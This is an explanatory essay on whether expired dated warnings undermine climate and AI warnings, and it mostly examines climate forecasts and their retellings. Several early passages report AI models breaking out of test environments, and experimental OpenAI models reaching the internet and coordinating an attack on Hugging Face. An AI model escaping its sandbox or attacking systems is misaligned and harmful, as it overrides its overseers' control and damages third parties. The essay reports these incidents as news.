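# Failed dated predictions and the credibility of climate and AI warnings

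## What is the argument from failed predictions, and who makes it?

The argument from failed predictions is the inference that a present warning deserves little belief because earlier warnings of its kind did not come true. Skeptics of environmental warnings have made it in books, newspaper columns and congressional testimony since at least the early 1990s. They usually make it with a list: a named person, a year, a catastrophe, and the plain fact that the catastrophe never came. More recently people have turned it on warnings about artificial intelligence. ("Skeptic" here means anyone who disputes a warning or its urgency, whatever the reason. Plenty of skeptics accept that the planet is warming or that AI is dangerous.)

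The two subjects became linked in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its chief rival, OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In seven posts on X he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a widely repeated line, he said the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), published in Fortune. Readers had reason to be worried, since both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, replied that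 Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Three days after the resignation, the opinion site Issues & Insights responded with an editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). It opened with Coxon's warning, a 2018 warning from the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 prediction that 100 to 200 million people would starve to death every year for a decade. Further down, it cited President Jimmy Carter's warning about the world running out of oil. The editorial board wrote that it might have worried about AI "if we hadn't heard countless predictions from 'experts' over the years."

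Watts Up With That?, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science, ran two similar pieces. Worrall (2026), in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, complained of articles telling readers they will die "by 2030, 2027, or insert your year number." A guest post two days later, *Pumpkin Spice and the AI Apocalypse* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), listed "yet another" alarmed Anthropic researcher among the rituals of an American autumn. Much of Worrall's article, however, makes a different case, which doesn't depend on how old forecasts turned out. Worrall argues that physical manufacturing is hard, so a self-copying AI would soon run short of parts, and that scientists worked out how to make a devastating virus without any AI.

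The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that governments exaggerate threats to security. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) drew the expired forecasts from war rather than the environment. He cited the claim after 1918 that the next war would wipe out European civilization, Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward nuclear war, and later alarms about Japan, China and terrorism. He also noticed a problem that the other critics missed. Unlike Morgenthau, someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity within a decade has an easy way out if it doesn't happen. Mueller joked that if everybody is still here in ten years, the alarmists "will be free to proclaim triumphally that they were 90 percent right." His serious complaint is that no outcome short of extinction could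 discredit such a forecast.

President Donald Trump joined in on September 14 with six posts. He called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam," AFP reported in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). A week later he added the argument from failed predictions, writing that "the same people" who had said global warming would leave everyone dead in twelve years were now saying that AI would kill us. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) printed the post and pointed out that its claim of a cooling planet contradicts NASA. The post came just in time for Climate Week in New York, Gearino (2026) noted in *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial*. People who take both warnings seriously draw the parallel too. Krugman (2026), in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, calls AI and climate "the same story of mass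 destruction" and considers both dangers real.

Not everyone who makes the argument wants less regulation. Jones (2026) published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* on the site of Pull the Plug, a British campaign that organizes marches against AI. It accuses the industry of "criti-hype," meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. Jones lists failed warnings about lost jobs and lost control alongside failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would end within two years and Elon Musk's that a man would be on Mars within ten. Jones thinks that talk of extinction hides everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias, and that it leads the public to suspect any call for regulation is a trick against smaller competitors. On this view, false alarms do harm because some of the danger is real, and Jones names AI-built bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure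 as serious risks.

Jones overreached in one place, writing in October 2026 that none of the industry's earlier warnings, including those about loss of control, had come true. According to RTL Today, OpenAI had by then reported that its experimental models had left their secure test spaces, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. That was a loss of control, though far short of extinction.

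### The parts of a dated warning

A dated warning is a public statement that a serious harm will or may occur by a stated time. If the harm has not occurred by then, the warning was a false alarm. Dated warnings are often hard to score because they have five parts (an event, a date, a probability, a condition and a speaker), and people who retell them tend to keep only the event and the date.

Coxon's prediction, given above, is the first of four examples. By Jones's account, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10 percent over roughly ten years. In 1970 the Harvard biologist George Wald said that civilization would end within 15 or 30 years "unless immediate action is taken." The economist Walter Williams revived that remark for Earth Day in a 2017 column, *Here's How Wrong Past Environmental Predictions Have Been*. The fourth example, Carter's, comes from his televised address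 on energy in April 1977.

| Warning | Event | Date | Probability | Condition | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could," no number | None in that sentence | AI researcher, reporting what colleagues believe |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | About ten years | 10 percent | None quoted | AI researcher, giving a personal estimate |
| Wald, 1970 | Civilization ends | 15 or 30 years | "Will" | Unless people act at once | Biologist |
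| Carter, 1977 | World uses up its proven oil reserves | End of the 1980s | "Could" | If consumption keeps growing 5 percent a year | Politician |

Of the four statements, only Wald's, with its "will", comes close to the unqualified prediction most people picture when they hear that a prediction failed. Coxon's is strictly a claim about what his colleagues believe, not a forecast. Anyone can check it now by asking them, and Hubinger's reply supports it. If humanity is alive and well in 2031, that won't show Coxon's claim was wrong, though it might show that his colleagues were wrong about AI.

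Probability causes the most trouble in forecasts about AI. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, very often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Definitions of AGI differ, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition.

Timelines tend to reach the public as a single year, which can be either the median date or the modal year. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, which may still be improbable. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5 percent chance of happening in each year from 2030 to 2034, 15 percent in 2035, 10 percent in 2036, and leaves the rest for later or never. The modal year is 2035, and the median date is the end of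 2036. If a headline named 2035 and the event hasn't happened by the end of that year, the prediction will look wrong, even though the forecaster gave the event only a 40 percent chance of happening by then.

The date in a warning can also be an action deadline, by which something must be done to avoid a later harm. The Thunberg line in the editorial, for example, makes humanity's survival depend on giving up fossil fuels within five years, but it gives no date for the end of humanity. If a doctor tells a smoker to quit by forty or die of it, the smoker's good health at forty-one doesn't prove the doctor wrong. The claim about fossil fuels may well be wrong, but nobody could have found that out by checking whether humanity still existed in 2023. Trump's "twelve years" has a similar origin. In 2018 the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030,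 and within months politicians and campaigners were talking as though the world would end in twelve years.

A projection describes what would happen under specified conditions, such as a given path of emissions, without claiming that those conditions will occur. If they don't, the projection has neither succeeded nor failed, and a fair test must apply the same method to the conditions that did occur.

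Two UN bodies with different roles come up often in these disputes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Its scientists review published work rather than run experiments, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) coordinates environmental policy. Its officials made several of the disputed warnings, speaking as administrators, with no panel of scientists to approve the wording.

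### How the lists are made and how they travel

The argument is at least a generation old. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*, published *Eco-Scam: The False Prophets of Ecological Apocalypse* in 1993 and listed the book among his credentials in testimony submitted to a House subcommittee (Bailey, 2004). By then he was also an adjunct scholar at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The institute produced the list of failed predictions that most people have seen in some form.

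Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled "Wrong Again: 50 Years of Failed Eco-pocalyptic Predictions" in September 2019. It lists about thirty items, many of them reproductions of old newspaper stories, on famine, a coming ice age, acid rain, rising seas and the disappearance of Arctic ice. Ebell and Milloy wrote that none of the apocalyptic predictions "with due dates as of today" had come true (quoted in The Washington Times, 2019). The clippings are a strength of the list because readers who doubt that a respectable newspaper once announced an ice age can check the page. But a clipping can't show how much of the alarm came from the scientist and how much from the reporter or headline writer.

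The list circulated when climate was in the news. The Washington Free Beacon, in *Decades of Failed Eco-Pocalypse Predictions*, linked it to Thunberg's appearance before a congressional committee, and The Washington Times ran it during that year's Climate Week. Williams then based a syndicated column on it, *Idiotic Environmental Predictions* (2019), which appeared in The Daily Signal and in local papers, including Pennsylvania's Butler Eagle, as *Idiotic environmental predictions*. One item dated from August 1969, when Ehrlich told *The New York Times* that the whole human race would vanish "in a cloud of blue steam" within two decades, barring extreme luck. Fifty years later, the Butler Eagle printed this prediction as evidence about climate policy.

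The blog Watts Up With That? keeps a *Failed Climate Prediction Timeline*, linked from its main menu and indexed by year from 1960. The editors were still revising it in December 2026. When the blog's writers turned to the subject of AI in September 2026, readers could already use the menu to find decades of climate warnings whose dates had passed.

Trump made the most prominent version of the argument on September 23, 2025, in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He called climate change "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world" and cited two dated warnings, a 1982 statement by UNEP's executive director about catastrophe by 2000 and a 1989 statement by another UN official about nations being wiped off the map. The second had been on the institute's list since 2019. He added that people in the 1920s and 1930s had predicted that global cooling would kill the world, but he didn't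 name any of them. He concluded that all such predictions by the UN "and many others" were wrong, and told the governments present that their countries would fail unless they gave up green energy policies. Two statements are a small sample for a claim about all such predictions, and neither came from the IPCC, which did not exist in 1982 and had yet to publish its first report in 1989. But both came from UN officials, which made them awkward for a UN audience to dismiss. White House advisers had already made a similar complaint about forecasts of AGI.

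### The argument in its strongest form

Trump's version of September 2026 rests on the speakers: the *same people* were wrong before. As a claim about who is warning, this mostly fails. Ehrlich studied butterflies and Carter was a politician, while Coxon trained language models and was not alive when either of them spoke. A skeptic does better to drop the speakers and talk about the kind of warning, which is what Issues & Insights and Mueller did. Williams had put the inference openly in 2017, proposing to look at past predictions to decide "how much confidence we can have" in present ones. Spelled out, it goes like this:

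1. For more than fifty years prominent people, many of them scientists, have publicly warned that a catastrophe would arrive by a stated time.
2. Where the time has run out, the catastrophe has almost never arrived on anything like the stated scale.
3. Someone who cannot check a warning directly should start from how often warnings of its kind have come true.
4. The present warning is of that kind. Its makers extend a trend until it ends in disaster, they gain attention, money or influence from alarm, and they have shown the public no evidence of a sort that the earlier warnings lacked.
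5. So the present warning deserves little belief until its makers produce such evidence.

This argument is respectable. Premise 3 is the ordinary good sense people use when they discount a contractor's promised completion date, and the argument doesn't claim that the warning is false or require anyone to be lying. Its proponents can also explain why warnings might be exaggerated even when the research behind them is sound. Ebell and Milloy blamed "a media eager for sensational headlines," and if editors do pick the most frightening version of every finding, the warnings that reach the public will be more alarming than the average warning a scientist would sign. Williams asked readers how many restrictions and taxes they would have urged at the time to avoid calamities that never came. Anyone who thinks a small chance of disaster justifies expensive action should have an answer, because the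 same reasoning would have applied to most of the items on the list.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also where the AI case differs most from the older ones. Coxon worked on the technology he was warning about, and his incentives are less clear than the argument requires. The Associated Press noted in Fortune that skeptics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. This explains why a company might exaggerate better than it explains why an employee would quit. But knowing how to train a model doesn't mean knowing how to forecast human extinction, and Jones was right that the posts offered little detail on how it would happen. Whether the premises are true of a given list is a separate question from how much a record of missed dates should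 lower anyone's confidence, and the lists also have problems.

### Where a list can mislead

Predictions lose their conditions and qualifiers when people repeat them. Within three days of Coxon's statement, the epigraph of the Issues & Insights editorial quoted him, with his name and the year, as saying "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." It left out the colleagues to whom he had attributed this belief and changed "could" to "can." The board quoted the sentence correctly a few lines further down, so this looks like compression rather than an attempt to deceive. But the epigraph is short enough to fit on a list, and anyone who copies it in 2031 will be attributing to Coxon an unqualified prediction he never made. The editorial also dropped a condition from Carter's warning that "we could use up all the proven reserves of oil" by the end of the 1980s. In the address, the sentence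 begins with an "if": consumption would have to keep rising 5 percent a year. World oil use fell in the early 1980s, so the prediction was never tested.

Putting a condition back doesn't always save the warning, though. If people did what the speaker asked, the absence of disaster is no evidence against the speaker, but if they didn't and nothing happened, the skeptic has a fair point. Wald's "unless immediate action is taken" is so loose that he could have claimed credit for any outcome. But by any normal standard governments did not take immediate action against the problems facing mankind, and civilization was still there in 2000, so his prediction failed. Ehrlich's "unless we're extremely lucky" is less a condition than an excuse in case he was wrong. Williams quoted both men with the "unless" intact, and neither column is any weaker for it.

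Ebell and Milloy described their collection as coming from "notable people in government and science," a phrase that groups officials with scientists and that the Washington Free Beacon repeated. The list includes Al Gore, the then Prince Charles and UN officials, so a reader who concludes that climate science has a terrible record has learned mainly about politicians, a prince and some newspapers. But some of the predictions did come from scientists. Ehrlich held a chair at Stanford, and Wald had a Nobel Prize, although he won it for research on the eye. Both spoke confidently outside their own research, and the public has every right to hold that against scientists, but it is a different failing from a bad climate model.

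A list of failed predictions can't establish a failure rate, because it counts the misses but not the total number of predictions. Thirty misses would be damning out of thirty-two dated warnings but a good record out of three hundred. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth from a collection whose compilers looked for "notably wild" predictions, since a sober forecast that came out about right would not have qualified. This matters less for forecasts of the end of the world, where the number of successes is zero and more searching wouldn't change it. It matters a great deal for smaller predictions, such as how much the planet would warm or how fast ice would disappear, because those can turn out to be right.

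Finally, the lists pool subjects that have little to do with each other. Issues & Insights covered famine, oil, climate and AI in a few paragraphs, and the institute's list includes warnings of both a coming ice age and a warming planet. Whether that is a fault depends on what the skeptic wants to prove. Mueller was writing about a human weakness for cosmic alarm, and more varied examples make that case stronger. A skeptic who wants to prove something about climate models has to leave out the famines, because Ehrlich's error was about how much food farmers could grow, not how much carbon dioxide warms the air. Similarly, the errors of 1970 aren't evidence about what a language model might do in 2030.

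## What did the expired climate warnings actually say?

The warning about drowned nations came from an interview that Noel Brown gave to Peter James Spielmann, an Associated Press reporter, on June 28, 1989. Brown ran UNEP's New York office and was an administrator, not a climate scientist. The story ran the next day as *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* (Associated Press, 1989). Most people who have come across it since know only its first sentence, in which a senior UN official says that rising seas could wipe out entire nations "if the global warming trend is not reversed by the year 2000."

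The year 2000 is the deadline for reversing the warming trend, and the sentence gives no date for the flooding. The wording is also Spielmann's, since none of it is in quotation marks. So is the wording of the third paragraph, which gives governments ten years to solve the greenhouse effect "before it goes beyond human control." When Spielmann does quote Brown on timing, much further down, the claim is weaker: within ten years "we have an opportunity to start the stabilizing process." Brown may well have said the stronger things too, as Spielmann attributes them to him. But starting to stabilize the climate by 1999 is a much smaller job than reversing global warming by 2000, and Spielmann quotes Brown directly only on the smaller one.

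The story next predicts that the seas will rise by up to three feet, again with no year. It adds that a sixth of Bangladesh could flood, displacing a quarter of its 90 million people, and that Egypt could lose a fifth of its arable land in the Nile Delta. Spielmann credited these figures to a joint study by UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The fact-checking site Snopes, in *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019), matched them to papers for a conference that the EPA and others held in Miami five months after the interview, and supposed that drafts were already circulating.

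*Changing Climate and the Coast*, the conference report edited by Titus (1990), describes what a sea level rise of a given height would flood rather than when it would happen. A one-metre rise would flood 15 percent of Bangladesh according to the passage that Snopes quoted, and 17 percent according to a related paper, *Greenhouse Effect, Sea Level Rise and Land Use*. Spielmann's "one-sixth" falls between the two. A two-metre rise would flood Bangladesh's capital and more than half the populated islands of the Maldives. A fifth of Egypt's farmland lay less than two metres above the sea, so the news story seems to combine an Egyptian figure for a two-metre rise with a Bangladeshi figure for a one-metre rise, which readers could not have known from the story.

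The conference report forecast 25 to 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050, a figure taken from the IPCC's scientists. That is less than half of Brown's three feet, even after sixty years. Snopes found no ten-year window in the papers and could not trace the deadline to any UN report. Milliman, Broadus and Gable (1989) published more frightening numbers that year, but for 2100. In *Environmental and economic implications of rising sea level and subsiding deltas*, they calculated that the sea could by then stand as much as 3.3 metres higher at the Nile delta and 4.5 metres higher at Bangladesh's, partly because the land there is sinking.

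Brown's only dated physical forecast was a "most conservative" estimate that the planet would warm by 1 to 7 degrees in the next 30 years (Fahrenheit, to judge from his comparison with the last ice age). It warmed by roughly 1 degree, the bottom of his range. He also told the Associated Press that a "significant rise of the sea levels" would become a worry if warming exceeded about 3 degrees. Even at the top of his range, steady warming would not have reached 3 degrees by 2000, so he can hardly have meant that countries would be under water by then.

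The warning was still a poor one. Its range of 1 to 7 degrees was too wide to be called a conservative estimate. Three feet of sea-level rise would not have submerged all of the Maldives, since the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the figure for that at two metres. The same page does quote the Maldivian president, Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, telling the UN in 1987 that a storm surge on top of a one-metre rise would be "catastrophic and possibly fatal to the nation." The worst overstatement was that the greenhouse effect would escape human control after ten years. Some further sea-level rise was already unavoidable in 1989, as the IPCC's scientists said at the time, but how far the planet warms still depends on how much people emit. A skeptic can fairly point out that governments missed Brown's deadline and that UN officials then kept announcing new ones.

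Another UNEP official gave much the same warning that summer but set no deadline. Stjepan Keckes, the agency's director of ocean and coastal affairs, told a reporter that the world faced a "loss of nations," and cited the same threat to a fifth of Egypt's arable land. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Warming Likely to Produce New Boat People* said this might happen "some day." Keckes's warning was no milder than Brown's, and he speculated that the seas could rise a yard in a year if the polar icecaps cracked.

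### How Brown's date moved

Brown's interview resurfaced in May 2019, when a Facebook user posted a screenshot of the headline and first sentence with the date emphasized. LaCapria (2019), in *Is a 1989 'U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked' Article Authentic?*, confirmed that the text was real. Several retellings are more faithful than their tone suggests. *Flashback to 1989*, from the conservative site The Western Journal, correctly treated "by 2000" as the deadline for checking the warming, though it added that after ten years "the fate of the Earth is sealed." *Doomsday Addiction*, from the farming site AgWeb, was less careful and said the Associated Press had put the destruction itself within "a tight, 11-year window."

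*A Short History of Climate Alarm* (2021), by the accountant Paul Homewood, shows how easily a deadline for action can be mistaken for a date of disaster. The pamphlet, written for the Global Warming Policy Forum, a British group critical of climate policy, says Brown "gave us until 2000 to save the planet," which is about right. But the next sentence treats that deadline as the predicted date of disaster, saying that "the impending date of doom" has moved back ever since. Homewood also calls Brown director of UNEP's New York office on the first page but director of UNEP by the eighth. Daily Friend's *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021), published on a South African site, took most of its history from the pamphlet and also called Brown director of UNEP. Brown's statement had been distorted in such ways for at least six years by the time Trump used it at the UN in 2025.

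Brown's defenders made mistakes too. LaCapria concluded that the predictions had not failed, because scientists had since seen worse heat waves, wildfires and coastal floods. Those harms are real, but they are not evidence that the world lost its chance to control global warming in 2000.

### Two warnings that failed

Mostafa Tolba's warning is much better evidence for the skeptics. Tolba, an Egyptian plant physiologist and microbiologist, was UNEP's executive director. When he opened the agency's tenth-anniversary meeting in Nairobi in May 1982, he said that by the turn of the century there would be an environmental catastrophe bringing "devastation as complete, as irreversible as any nuclear holocaust." AgWeb quotes the line without any condition, but newspapers at the time reported that nations would face this if they kept to their present policies.

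Tolba predicted that the harm itself would come by 2000 unless governments changed course. Nothing resembling the aftermath of a nuclear war had happened to the environment by then. Governments did change course on some matters, above all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, where Tolba himself led the negotiations. But they did not do so on most of what the Nairobi delegates discussed, and forests went on shrinking, so the condition does not excuse his prediction. It was a false alarm from the head of the responsible agency, a man with scientific training, and skeptics are right to count it.

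They are wrong to count it against climate science, though. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN environment meeting seeks worldwide effort* (1982) listed "atmospheric changes" as only one of the delegates' worries, along with forests, soil, water, sea pollution and toxic chemicals. When Trump repeated the prediction at the UN, he said it had been about climate change. Tolba also had a reason to be dramatic. His agency was short of money, and the journal introduction to *An interview with UNEP's chief* describes how he had toured the world's capitals beforehand to get governments interested in the meeting. In 1990 he did set a climate deadline, saying that the world would win or lose the struggle "in the first years of the 1990s."

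The Maldives report also gave a date for the harm. It was a short item from the French news agency AFP, published in Australia as *Threat to Islands* (The Canberra Times, 1988). According to unnamed "authorities," the rising sea was threatening to cover the entire country, all 1,196 islands, within 30 years. The only official named, environmental affairs director Hussein Shihab, instead expected the sea to rise 20 to 30 centimetres in the next 20 to 40 years. He thought this could be "catastrophic" for most of the islands because they were no more than a metre high.

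A rise of 30 centimetres wouldn't cover an island a metre high. Another official may have had a much larger rise in mind, or someone at AFP may have turned the catastrophe Shihab warned of into the complete flooding of the islands and dated it to the middle of his range of years. The claim spread, and a year later the magazine New Internationalist (1989) said, without naming a source, that the sea threatened to engulf the islands within 30 years.

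The AFP report attached no condition that could excuse its failed prediction. By 2018 the islands were still there and their population had more than doubled, from 200,000 to over 417,000, as the Daily Caller News Foundation's *30 Years Ago Officials Predicted The Maldives Would Be Swallowed By The Sea* pointed out. The report also predicted that the drinking water would run out in 1992, which did not happen. The deadline for Shihab's own figure is 2028 at the latest, but that figure also looks too high, because satellites measured a worldwide sea-level rise of only about 10 centimetres in the three decades after 1993.

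Maldivian leaders were usually vaguer than this. In a speech published on the Maldives President's Office website, Gayoom told a summit of South Asian governments that the rising sea "may, in the next few decades," become a critical problem. India Environment Portal's *Threat from the sea* reports that he later cited the IPCC's figures for sea-level rise, about 20 centimetres by 2030 and 65 by the end of the 21st century. By 1997 Shihab, who had left the job, had stopped giving years, and said in the Los Angeles Times' *Maldives Faces Global Warming 'Goliath'* that the country could be under water "sometime in the future" if nobody acted.

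Skeptics often add that coral islands are growing. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited surveys by the coastal scientist Paul Kench, who found that most of the Pacific atolls he examined had gained land. This is a good reason to doubt that a rising sea simply covers a flat island. It is also consistent with the Miami conference report, which explains that reefs supply atolls with sand and that the islands can keep pace with the sea as long as it rises slowly. The same Daily Caller article mentions a projection that waves will spoil many atolls' fresh water by the middle of this century, which could force people to leave islands that are still above water. Taipei Times (2023) reported that 80 percent of the Maldives' land was less than a metre above the sea, and that the new president had just ruled out buying land abroad and was relying on sea walls.

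### The Arctic forecasts

Officials made the warnings discussed so far, but the people who got the Arctic date wrong were specialists in the subject.

In September 2007, Arctic summer sea ice shrank to a then-record low. That December, Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, said northern waters could be free of summer ice within five or six years. Jay Zwally of NASA gave the date as 2012. In 2012, with the ice at a new low, Peter Wadhams, who led a polar ocean group at Cambridge, said the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016. According to Homewood, who collected these predictions, Wadhams said in 2014 that the ice might last until 2020, and in 2016 he expected it to disappear that summer.

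None of this happened. The lowest daily extent recorded by the US National Snow and Ice Data Center between 2012 and 2025 was about 3.4 million square kilometres, in September 2012. Researchers usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres is left, because some ice remains along the coasts of Greenland and Canada long after the open ocean has cleared. Wadhams used this standard threshold, although Homewood found it curious that he did. The ice covered more than 4 million square kilometres in September 2016, when Wadhams expected it to fall below the threshold, and about 4.6 million in September 2025.

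These scientists were right that the ice would shrink. Late-summer ice covered around 7 million square kilometres in the early 1980s, and about a third of that has gone. Homewood wrote in 2021 that the ice had not fallen below 4 million square kilometres in any year since 2012, but it had in 2020, so his account makes the ice look a little healthier than it was. But Maslowski and Wadhams forecast the date, and they were badly wrong about it. They assumed that a steep decline would continue at the same rate or speed up, and it slowed down. Most of their colleagues disagreed with them, but that is little defence of their forecasts. In 2007 the IPCC expected late-summer ice to last until the latter part of the century, a forecast that newspapers had little reason to put on the front page.

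Al Gore, the former US vice president, brought the early dates to a larger audience. In his Nobel lecture in December 2007, he said that the summer ice could disappear in less than 22 years according to one study, which would be by 2029, and in as little as seven according to another, by US Navy researchers. Two years later, at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, he said that some of Maslowski's models suggested a 75 percent chance that the Arctic would be ice-free during some of the summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski told *The Times* of London that he would never estimate a likelihood so exactly. Gore's office replied that the figure came from a conversation with Maslowski some years earlier.

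Gore gave a probability and named a scientist, but he overstated what the scientist was prepared to say. In the headings of their list, Ebell and Milloy have him predicting an ice-free Arctic by 2013 and then moving the date to 2014. They leave out "could" and the 75 percent, which are Gore's best excuse. It is a weak excuse, because a forecaster who gives something a 75 percent chance expects it to happen, and the Arctic didn't come close to being ice-free.

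Maslowski hedged more in print than in interviews. In a 2012 review, he and his colleagues extrapolated the decline in ice volume and projected a nearly ice-free summer in 2016, give or take three years, a range that ended in 2019. They described this highly uncertain estimate as a lower bound on when such a summer might occur.

### Thunberg's tweet

On June 21, 2018, Greta Thunberg tweeted that, according to "a top climate scientist," climate change would "wipe out all of humanity" unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years. She was fifteen, and two months away from starting the school strike that made her famous. Many lists of failed climate predictions open with this tweet. Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn't predict the world would end in June 2023* gives its wording, which she copied from the first paragraph of an online article she linked to. She later deleted the tweet, and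 the article is no longer online.

The scientist was James Anderson, a Harvard professor of atmospheric chemistry, who told the Associated Press in 2023 that the claim about wiping out humanity was a "complete fabrication." Full Fact found no recording or transcript of the speech, so his exact words are unknown. *Forbes* had reported in January 2018 that he gave the Arctic's permanent ice essentially no chance of surviving beyond 2022. If the report was accurate, Anderson did make a dated forecast that failed, but it was about Arctic ice rather than human extinction.

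People did not stop using fossil fuels, and the five years ran out in June 2023. A Conservative member of the British parliament, Craig Mackinlay, then tweeted that the world was "still turning" and called this another wrong doomsday prediction. He had mistaken an action deadline for the date of the harm. Still, the claim she passed on implies that humanity has been doomed since 2023, and nothing in the IPCC's reports supports that.

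| Speaker | Event | Date | Condition | Outcome | Later retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolba, 1982 | Environmental devastation like that of a nuclear war | Turn of the century | If nations keep their present policies | False alarm | Trump: a prediction about climate change |
| Unnamed Maldivian authorities, 1988 | The sea covers the whole country | Within 30 years | None | False alarm | Daily Caller News Foundation: broadly accurate |
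| Brown, 1989 | Rising seas wipe out entire nations | None for the flooding; 2000 for reversing the warming | If the warming trend continues | Governments missed the deadline; no nation has drowned so far | AgWeb: destruction within 11 years |
| Maslowski, 2007 | Arctic free of summer ice | 2012 or 2013 | None | Did not happen | Homewood: accurate on the date |
| Gore, 2009 | Arctic free of ice in some summer months, 75 percent chance | 2014 to 2016 | None | Did not happen | Ebell and Milloy: a flat prediction |
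| Wadhams, 2012 | Arctic free of summer ice | 2015 or 2016 | None | Did not happen | Homewood: accurate on the date |
| Thunberg, 2018, copying an article | Climate change wipes out humanity | None for the extinction; 2023 for giving up fossil fuels | Unless people stop using fossil fuels | People missed the deadline; humanity is still here | Mackinlay: doomsday due in 2023 |

### Counting the forecasts

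Famous cases can't show how common such warnings are. In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, who study risk and decisions at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to count them by gathering 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates in 48 of them had passed. The average time between a forecast and its predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years for the 11 forecasts made before 2000 to 21 years for the other 68.

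At least some of the 48 expired forecasts were deadlines for action, like Brown's and Thunberg's. Rode and Fischbeck singled out Prince Charles as a repeat offender, for example, and his warnings were about how long the world had left to act. Their description of all 48 as wrong is therefore too simple, and fewer than 48 predicted catastrophes failed to arrive on time. If their averages mix years left to act with years left before disaster, they don't measure how far away people thought the disaster was.

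The study's findings on uncertainty don't depend on that distinction. About 43 percent of the forecasts didn't mention uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of their forecasts, and everyone else in fewer than half. Forecasts that included uncertainty also had a smaller presence online. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may prefer non-scientists because they sound more certain, not because of hostility to science. Fame might also explain some of this, since someone as well known as a prince gets coverage however he phrases a forecast. But the pattern fits the Arctic case, where the news reported rounder dates instead of the "2016, give or take three years" that a scientist had published in a journal. People who learned about climate change mainly from headlines would have seen less cautious forecasts than the ones scientists made.

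Some people replaced one date with another. Rode and Fischbeck named two, Prince Charles and Paul Ehrlich, whose predictions of environmental collapse went back to 1970 and who called them nearly certain. Homewood lists Charles's dates. In July 2009 Charles calculated that the world had 96 months left, until July 2017. In July 2015, two years before that deadline, he said 35 years, which moved it to 2050. In July 2019 he said the next 18 months would decide the matter, which moved it to the start of 2021, and in February 2020 he said ten years, which moved it to 2030. A campaigner may have a decent reason to move a missed deadline, such as settling for a less ambitious goal, but no such reason explains why Charles moved his 33 years later and then most of the way back.

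Politicians as a group also carried on past deadlines that some of them had announced. Gore said in 2006 that the world had ten years before a point of no return, and Gordon Brown, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2009 that it had fewer than 50 days before it would be "irretrievably too late." The conference Brown was talking about ended without the deal he wanted, and governments kept negotiating as though it were not too late. This suggests that the speakers never fully believed in the deadline.

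Homewood concedes that none of these deadlines had any scientific basis attached and that the IPCC's official reports "invariably shy away from making such predictions." That is true of the reports, but the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, said in 2007 that if there was no action before 2012, "that's too late," a line that AgWeb includes in its list. Pachauri was an engineer and economist, and no panel of scientists had approved the statement. But given his position, a newspaper reader could hardly have known that he was speaking only for himself.

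## How did climate scientists state timing, and how did their projections turn out?

When Pachauri gave the world until 2012, he skipped the procedure that his own panel follows. The IPCC's authors estimate how much the planet would warm by a given decade if people emitted a given amount of greenhouse gas, and they say how sure they are. They get there in four steps:

1. They assume a path of future emissions, called a scenario. Nobody knows which path people will choose, so they use several, from fast growth to deep cuts.
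2. They work out how much extra energy the added gases would trap. Scientists call this the forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7.
3. They calculate the warming with climate models, which are simulations of the atmosphere and oceans. Some models respond more strongly than others to the same forcing, so the answer is a range.
4. They attach agreed words for how likely the result is and how good the evidence is.

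For steady changes over a few decades, warming in the third step roughly equals TCR times added forcing, divided by 3.7. TCR, the transient climate response, is how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has gradually doubled. If TCR is 1.8°C and forcing grows by 0.4 watts per square metre each decade, the planet warms by about 0.2°C a decade. A projection can therefore miss because people emitted more or less than the modelers assumed, or because the modelers made a mistake about the climate itself by misjudging how strongly it responds.

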